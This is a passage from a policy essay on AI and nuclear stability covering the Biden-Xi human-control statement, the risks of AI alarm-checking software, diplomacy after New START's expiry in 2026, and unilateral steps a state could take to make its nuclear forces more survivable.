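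### What Biden and Xi agreed

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's public agreement a valuable first step.

The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It sets no rules for software that detects missiles, ranks threats or drafts a president's options, and a president who followed an AI system's advice without question would still have made the decision. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, a stronger promise than Su and colleagues report.

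The two presidents' statement discourages one dangerous response to fear, which is to let a machine retaliate, but it does not address detection. Either country could use AI to hunt the other's submarines and launchers without breaking its commitment, so the statement gives neither government a reason to trust its hidden forces more.

Britain, France and the United States had gone further in a 2022 paper, which also covered human control over actions "critical to informing" a decision on nuclear use. Pakistan has endorsed an international document that includes human control over nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea as of October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", wording that allows for a later change in position.

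Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on how to define it or hold each other to it. Kimball would add automated "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. Detailed reports could reassure a rival but also reveal which software to attack. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control, since it might seem to legitimise nuclear use so long as a human orders it.

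### Software that checks an alarm

AI could give leaders more time by checking warnings faster. Messmer supports exploring this but warns that the software could itself cause false alarms, partly because there is so little data from real nuclear crises. Human supervision does not always prevent errors. In 2003, supervised American Patriot air defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

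Software that speeds up the checking of alarms could cause more mistaken launches than it prevents if leaders trust it too much. Suppose staff take 3.5 minutes on average to dismiss a false alarm, leaders must decide after five, and they launch in response to 1% of alarms still unresolved. They would launch in response to about 24 of every 10,000 false alarms. Software that cut the average check to two minutes would reduce that to 8. But if the software also misclassified 2% of false alarms as real attacks, and leaders launched in response to 30% of those errors, it would add 60 mistaken launches. The total would be 68, nearly three times the number without the software.

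With these figures, the software would make the state safer only if it wrongly confirmed fewer than about one false alarm in 190. To show that with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test it on about 570 false alarms without it wrongly confirming any. NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983 contain six serious false alarms.

A safer design would let the software cast doubt on an alarm, for example by reporting a faulty sensor, but never confirm one. The software might wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, but a state able to ride out an attack can survive that mistake. Armed forces should also avoid using one program to interpret both satellite and radar data, because a single error could then make two supposedly independent sensors agree. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which plans software to combine such sources, will have to deal with this problem.

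### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Just afterwards, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described no dialogue between them. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

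President Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and Washington is not negotiating with either Russia or China.

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, which limited how many an attacker could aim at each mobile launcher, though it did not limit detection or alert levels. The Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would help hidden launchers survive, but China is unlikely to accept one because it would leave China with a much smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia.

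On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. Only two sentences of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concern nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable, and China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions. A dialogue about risk might still be useful, because the three could discuss notifying each other when they disperse nuclear forces without China accepting any limit on its arsenal. But the five official nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010, and the Arms Control Association sees no tangible results from it in arms control or disarmament.

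China and the United States have made more progress on communication. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). These were plans, and the channel can't help in a crisis until it is operating. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans in the loop on major military AI decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The hotline and missile launch notices between Washington and Moscow rest on separate agreements, so the end of New START did not cancel them.

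Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues more hopefully that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than traditional arms control, partly because armed forces adopt technology slowly, so a deal made now would remain relevant for years. Scharre and Depp likewise find that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon. The argument is persuasive for human control and warning software, where neither side has to give up much, but weaker for detection, because navies have spent decades trying to get better at finding submarines.

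### What one government could do alone

| Measure | Can one state do it alone? | Could a rival check it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines, tunnels, decoys | Yes | Only in part | Money, years of work, confused weapon counts |
| Routine dispersal with codes held back | Yes | The movement, but not the codes | Accidents, slower retaliation |
| Giving up launch on warning | Yes | No | Missiles in silos may be lost |
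| Taking missiles off alert | Yes, but safer if both do | In silos, but not at sea | A possible race to restore readiness |
| Software that only casts doubt on alarms | Yes | No | It may cast doubt on a real attack |
| Notices and hotlines | No, someone has to listen | Partly | A rival may learn something useful |
| Not following missile submarines in peacetime | Yes | Hardly | Less practice and intelligence for war |
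| Keeping short-flight missiles away | Yes, but unlikely without a trade | Yes | Fewer options in a conventional war |

A government that fears its forces could be found can take most of these steps without waiting for its rival. It would do best to start by hiding its forces better, because it can more easily give up launch on warning and take weapons off alert if those forces can survive an attack. The rival can help by not trailing the government's submarines or by moving its own missiles farther away, but only moving the missiles would be visible enough to reassure anyone quickly.

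Hiding missiles does less to reassure a government that mainly fears for its leaders. North Korea could repeal the automatic-strike clause of its 2022 law in a day at no expense, but Kim Jong Un wants the clause in case an attack kills him. South Korea could ease that fear by dropping its public plan to strike the North's leadership, but it relies on the plan to deter Kim.
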